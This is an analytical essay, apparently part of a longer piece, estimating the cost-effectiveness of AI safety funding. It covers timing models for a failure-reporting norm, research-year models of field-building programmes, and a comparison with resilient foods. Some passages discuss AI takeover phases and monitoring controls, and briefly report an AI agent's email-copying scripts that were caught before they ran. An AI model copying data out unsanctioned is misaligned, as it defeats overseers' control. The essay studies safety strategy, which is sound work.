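Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers would start reporting all their serious failures in 2035 without a campaign, and in 2031 if a campaign succeeds. If there is a 25 per cent chance that people first need the norm during those four years, a successful campaign is worth a quarter of the norm's full benefit. If the campaign has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, its expected value is a twentieth of the full benefit.

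To see how much the dates matter, take two guesses, also invented, about when people will first need the norm.

| When people first need the norm | Main guess | Early guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 20% | 50% |
| 2031–2034 | 25% | 20% |
| 2035–2044 | 25% | 10% |
| 2045 or later | 15% | 5% |
| Never | 15% | 15% |

The next table shows what share of the full benefit a successful campaign produces. It assumes that the norm arrives at the start of the year and is equally likely to be needed at any time within each period.

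| Arrival without the campaign | Arrival with it | Main guess | Early guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2031 | 6% | 5% |
| 2035 | 2031 | 25% | 20% |
| 2045 | 2031 | 50% | 30% |
| Never | 2031 | 65% | 35% |
| 2031 | 2028 | 15% | 38% |

On the main guess, if the norm would have formed in 2032 anyway, the campaign is worth about a tenth of what it would be worth if the norm would never have formed. Whether the norm would have formed in 2045 or never makes little difference. People who say that a safety culture will form by itself therefore weaken the case for early effort only if they mean that it will form soon.

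Expecting danger earlier lowers the value of any campaign that succeeds in 2031, because half the probability that the norm will be needed falls before then. But it more than doubles the value of a campaign that succeeds by 2028.

Few people can be sure whether a norm would have formed without a campaign. If there is a probability q that it would never have formed, and a probability 1 − q that it would have formed in 2035, the campaign is worth 65q + 25(1 − q) per cent of the full benefit on the main guess. That is 29 per cent when q is 0.1 and 45 per cent when q is 0.5.

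*AI safety has 12 months left* makes an extreme case for "never", giving reformers about a year to build safety into the industry before share sales and competition make this "permanently impossible". If that is right, any norm that misses the deadline belongs in the fourth row of the table. But "permanently" is hard to accept, because many American nuclear utilities had shareholders in 1979 and still created INPO after the accident at Three Mile Island.

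Norms can also lapse, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did in less than three years. If developers start reporting failures in 2031, stop in 2033 and start again in 2035, the campaign produces only half of the 25 per cent. A weak early norm can also do harm by displacing a stronger one. Suppose the campaign produces a norm half as effective as the one that would have formed in 2035, and people see no need to replace it. On the main guess, the campaign gains half of 25 per cent before 2035 and loses half of 40 per cent afterwards, for a net loss of 7.5 per cent of the full benefit.

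All of this depends on a default date that nobody can observe, and AI offers no case without advocates from which to estimate it.

### Counting research years

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) reports on cost-effectiveness models built for the Center for AI Safety. They cover three programmes for people who already work in machine learning: a workshop and a social gathering at the NeurIPS conference, and a contest to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in an AI model and a trigger sets off.

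The models measure benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is a year (2,000 hours) of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as robustness against deliberate attacks. The models convert other work into this unit, counting an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of the scientist's and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time as a tenth of an hour.

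For each participant, the model multiplies the weights for role and ability by a sum over the next 60 years. Each year's entry in that sum is

research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI.

The model calculates quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit. In the simplest example, 100 researchers attend an event that costs $100,000. Each has a 1 per cent chance of spending a 60-year career on robustness instead of on something irrelevant to safety. That makes 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in all, or 600 per million dollars.

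The trojan contest shows how much smaller a programme's estimated benefit can become when it is compared with what would have happened anyway. The Center considered trojan research ten times as relevant as robustness. It assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half of their research on trojans and the other half on subjects a tenth as relevant as robustness, which made their average relevance 5.05 before the contest. The Center guessed that the contest would shift 2 per cent of their later research towards trojans and raise the average to 5.15. Apart from the brief period when people worked on their entries, only that increase of 0.1 counts as a benefit of the contest.

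The Center discounts future research by 20 per cent a year, so a year of research done eight years from now is worth 17 per cent of one done today. It does this because research subfields often grow exponentially at first, and one more person matters far more in a field of three than in a field of 300. The Center reasons that if the study of what happens inside neural networks had started a year earlier, it might now have 20 per cent more researchers. This discount and the adjustments for productivity and for people who leave AI together reduce each programme's result by a factor of about 14.

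The table shows the results, along with two hypothetical grants to unusually able researchers for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

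The events were more cost-effective than the grants mainly because they cost only about $15 per person at the social, $200 at the workshop and $300 for the contest.

In the models, each event causes a small change of direction that lasts for years, but some participants might have made the same change later without it. If they would have made it n years later, and the effect is otherwise steady over a long career, a 20 per cent annual discount leaves 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the benefit, which is 20 per cent for one year and 49 per cent for three. At three years, the workshop's result would fall from 3,300 to about 1,600, still far more than the result for either grant. With no discount, only a tenth of the benefit would remain, because the event would have added three years to a thirty-year career. So people who strongly prefer research now to research later have less reason to worry that participants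 would have changed direction anyway.

### Why the largest result is fragile

The social's rate of 29,000 QARYs per million dollars is a poor guide to what a million dollars could buy, because nobody could spend that much on such gatherings. The event cost $5,200, about half of which went to fixed costs. When the Center tested higher labour costs, the budget could run out before the event supported any participants.

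The benefit is just as uncertain. At $15 per person, the budget implies about 350 participants, so the average participant gained 0.43 QARYs, or more than 800 hours of a scientist's time. The organisers' rough count included anybody who stayed for more than five minutes. Professors' tenfold weight explains part of the figure, but it is still high for a party. A reader who went through the code was also surprised, and wondered whether the Center knew of a valuable collaboration that began there.

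The results depend most on how much they assume an event changes the relevance of people's research. The Center asked practitioners for guesses, adjusted them for consistency and admitted that this was "not a robust method". It says a programme's final impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. The social's estimate is only nine times the workshop's, so a modest disagreement about relevance could reverse their order. A better study would compare participants' publications before and after an event with those of similar people who did not attend.

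Changing the discount rate hardly affects the ranking of these three events, because they all influence research that starts immediately. The rate matters much more when a donor compares them with programmes for students, which were estimated to produce between 4.7 and 340 QARYs per million dollars. An undergraduate may need eight years to finish a doctorate. At the Center's rate, a year of research done then is worth a sixth of a year today. Somebody who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, because stronger models will be available to study, would value it at more than four years today. These two valuations of the student's later research differ by a factor of about 25.

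### Why research years are not norms

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which applies the same framework to students, counts only benefits to technical safety research. Work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders therefore adds no QARYs. A researcher who persuades her laboratory to report its failures also adds none, unless somebody's research changes as a result.

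The NeurIPS workshop offered prizes to authors who added an analysis of extinction risk to their papers. If other authors had copied them, the workshop might have started a norm. The model counts only the prizes' possible influence on later research by the winners and other entrants. The Center also warns that its models leave out thresholds, such as the one in the naming game, and interactions between programmes.

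A donor could instead ask people in the field what influenced them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the funder's surveys suggest past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI risk. This is evidence that programmes can change careers. But people can't easily say what they would have done without a programme, and surveys of people now in the field leave out anyone a programme failed to interest. Evidence that a programme changed someone's career also doesn't show that their colleagues' habits changed.

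### Safety work that companies would pay for anyway

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, one writer on AI risk argued that much outside safety work adds almost nothing. The writer reasoned that companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than a dollar spent on making AI more capable. If a donor pays for some of that work, the company can spend less on safety.

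In an example with invented numbers, a company's first safety researcher brings in $10 million in commercial value, and each further one brings in $0.1 million less than the one before. The same salary spent elsewhere brings in $2 million. The company hires safety researchers until the next one would bring in less than that, which happens at about 80. If a donor provides ten researchers who do identical work, the company hires only 70, and the total is still 80. The donor may even do slight harm, because the company can spend the money it saves on developing AI faster.

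Suppose a break-in then frightens customers and makes each safety researcher worth $4 million more to the company. The company now wants 120 researchers, 40 more than it wanted before the break-in. The donor's spending did not add any researchers.

By this argument, donors should fund work with little commercial value. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly suggests that highly theoretical safety research adds to the total because it might not happen otherwise, while empirical research makes less difference because somebody else may do it.

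The September argument depends on companies noticing every profitable safety measure and adjusting smoothly. OpenAI's unused guardrails and Shah's account of DeepMind suggest they don't. An outsider who points out an overlooked safeguard can therefore achieve a lot, even if the safeguard would have paid for itself.

Outside work can also make a company's own work more valuable instead of replacing it, as Redwood's research did for DeepMind's monitoring. In the example, the company hires 90 researchers instead of 80 if outside research raises the value of each by $1 million. When research helps every developer, each company has reason to pay only for its own share of the benefit, so companies together will fund too little of this research.

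The writer conceded that people who care about extreme risks might do better work than a company would otherwise buy, particularly if the company would settle for a fix that taught its models to hide a problem. The writer also thought that this effect hadn't distorted donors' choices much so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to work on extreme risks.

Even where the argument holds, outside work usually has some value, because the company might have acted later without it. Under the main guess above, a safeguard that arrives six months early during 2027–2030 provides 2.5 per cent of its full benefit, and under the early guess about 6 per cent. Even these small shares may justify a cheap effort against a very large danger.

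The argument is weakest when applied to the norms that cost companies the most. A company gains little commercially by telling rivals about its failures or by delaying a product over an unanswered safety question, so it is unlikely to adopt such norms without pressure. The ranking of projects therefore depends mainly on how much of its own effort a company drops when somebody else does the work. If the company drops all of its effort, only work with no commercial value is useful. If it drops half, a project that companies would have paid for anyway is still the better choice when it would do three times as much good for the same money as one they would not have paid for.

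### Whether fewer warnings cancel the gain

The same writer went further and compared safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more worried, and they respond with more effort. That effort prevents failures, so people relax and effort falls again. If so, safety work that prevents a small failure also removes a reason to do more safety work later.

The conclusion depends on how capable AI is. The writer divided the future into three phases:

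1. AI systems can't take over, even if nobody restrains them.
2. They could take over if companies didn't monitor and restrict them.
3. They could take over despite such controls.

The writer wants small failures to remain visible in the first phase because they may persuade governments to act, and therefore suggests that companies not introduce some controls yet. Controls become essential in the second phase, and the writer is unsure how long they take to put in place. By the third phase, a safety failure may take the form of a takeover rather than a warning.

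The formula for warnings gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. In the earlier example with five years left, controls that prevented half of the warnings would cut the chance of a timely one from 78 to 53 per cent. If the reform would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, losing those warnings would raise the risk by about 2.5 points. The controls would therefore have to lower the risk directly by more than 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

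But controls can also produce warnings, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the email-copying scripts that its agent never ran. If companies publish what their monitors catch, people can learn from an attempt that did no damage. In the calculation, controls that halved the number of successful attacks but revealed an equal number of foiled ones would leave the rate of warnings unchanged. This makes a norm of reporting failures more valuable, because without it, good controls could leave everyone outside the company unaware of the danger.

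Leaving weak systems uncontrolled to teach a lesson would also expose other organisations to break-ins, and people might misread the lesson, as NASA misread its damaged seals. Nobody can confidently tell when the first phase ends and the second begins, so a company that waited too long could face its first serious test without having practised its controls.

*Notes on risk compensation* discusses this kind of offsetting effect, in which safety measures can lead people to take more risks, but says that a model with only this effect would not be realistic in any domain. The September writer likewise called the thermostat model simplified, since people may respond late, too little or too much. The writer also thought that preventing small warnings was at most slightly harmful, because somebody might have prevented the larger ones anyway.

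The writer preferred to fund policy advocacy and research on how countries could verify compliance with a treaty. Advocacy has a similar problem, because AI companies can respond by spending more on lobbying. The writer replied that this would at least cost the companies money, and that people don't trust technology companies. Both may be true, but the companies have far more money than their critics.

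### A comparison with resilient foods

Donors can also fund work on a different danger. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares safety work on AGI with research on feeding people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun. Resilient foods need little or no sunlight and include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas.

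The researchers expressed both benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential. They gave each uncertain input a range, drew 32,000 combinations at random and calculated the benefit per dollar for each. One version of the model uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author.

For AGI, they assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling all their work would avert another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Recruiting one researcher costs about $6 million over a career and eventually brings 2.3 people into the field. With logarithmic returns, that recruit averts about 0.02 per cent of the danger from AGI.

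The table shows the ratio of the good done by a dollar spent on resilient foods to the good done by a dollar spent on AGI safety, after AGI safety has received $3 billion. The percentages are the model's estimates of the probability that resilient foods are the better choice.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
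| Average over $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3 or 4 times (93%) |

A nuclear war could happen in any year, so the researchers recommended spending most of the money within a few years. They estimated that preparing one year sooner raises humanity's long-term value by an average of 0.2 per cent in the survey version and 0.008 per cent in Sandberg's.

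Those figures come from the same calculation as the value of bringing a norm forward, and multiplying the average inputs roughly reproduces them. In the survey version, nuclear war has a 0.6 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would destroy 42 per cent of humanity's potential, and preparation would prevent 30 per cent of that loss. These multiply to about 0.08 per cent. Smaller shocks, which cut world harvests by around a tenth, have a 3 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would destroy 13 per cent of humanity's potential. Preparation would again prevent 30 per cent of the loss, which adds 0.12 per cent. Sandberg thought such shocks would destroy only 0.03 per cent of humanity's potential, so they add almost nothing in his version.

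### What could reverse the comparison

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their inputs for resilient foods by setting the most important ones to pessimistic values. They had to change three at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's version, before AGI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on resilient foods. The survey version depended most on the long-term harm from smaller food shocks, and Sandberg's version on the probability of nuclear war.

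They didn't test the AGI inputs in this way, and the guess that doubling the work averts only 3 per cent of bad outcomes has a large effect on the result. Shah guessed that a very large effort would cut a 5 per cent risk to 3 or 4 per cent, averting 20 to 40 per cent of it. If doubling the work did that, AGI safety would be about 7 to 13 times as cost-effective as they calculated. It would then be more cost-effective than the 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods in both versions, though not the next dollar. Shah's numbers and the 3 per cent are both very rough.

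The people supplying the food estimates also had an interest in the subject. Only 8 of the 32 researchers invited to the survey replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with the organisation that ran it, which works on resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, along with the researchers' reply. One reviewer wanted a comparison with doing nothing, because comparing two causes only with each other can make a mediocre project look excellent if the other is poor. The reviewer also criticised the lack of any discount for later benefits, and thought it absurd that about $86 million could remove some 40 per cent of the impact of a nuclear war. The researchers agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low, and said they had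 wanted to attract money to resilient foods, not to take it away from AGI safety.

Discounting would shrink the benefits of both resilient foods and AGI safety, so it could weaken the absolute case for resilient foods more than their advantage over AGI safety. Higher costs would reduce that advantage directly. If preparation cost ten times as much, the average advantage over $100 million of spending would fall from 20 to 2 in the survey version and from 10 to 1 in Sandberg's.

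The ranking also depends on what would happen without the donor. Denkenberger and colleagues argued that billions of dollars already promised to AGI safety would pay for the best opportunities there. Food companies and disaster agencies, by contrast, weren't planning for a global catastrophe and might start much later or never.

Suppose somebody would have made the same food preparations five years later. The survey version assumes that preparations stay useful for 20 years on average, so the donor would deserve credit for about a quarter of the benefit. Sandberg's version assumes about 75 years, so the donor's share would be about a fifteenth. If the yearly risk stays constant and nothing changes on the AGI side, the advantage of food preparations over AGI safety at the 100 millionth dollar falls from a factor of 6 to 1.5 in the survey version. In Sandberg's version, it falls from 3 or 4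 to less than 0.3, which makes AGI safety the better choice.
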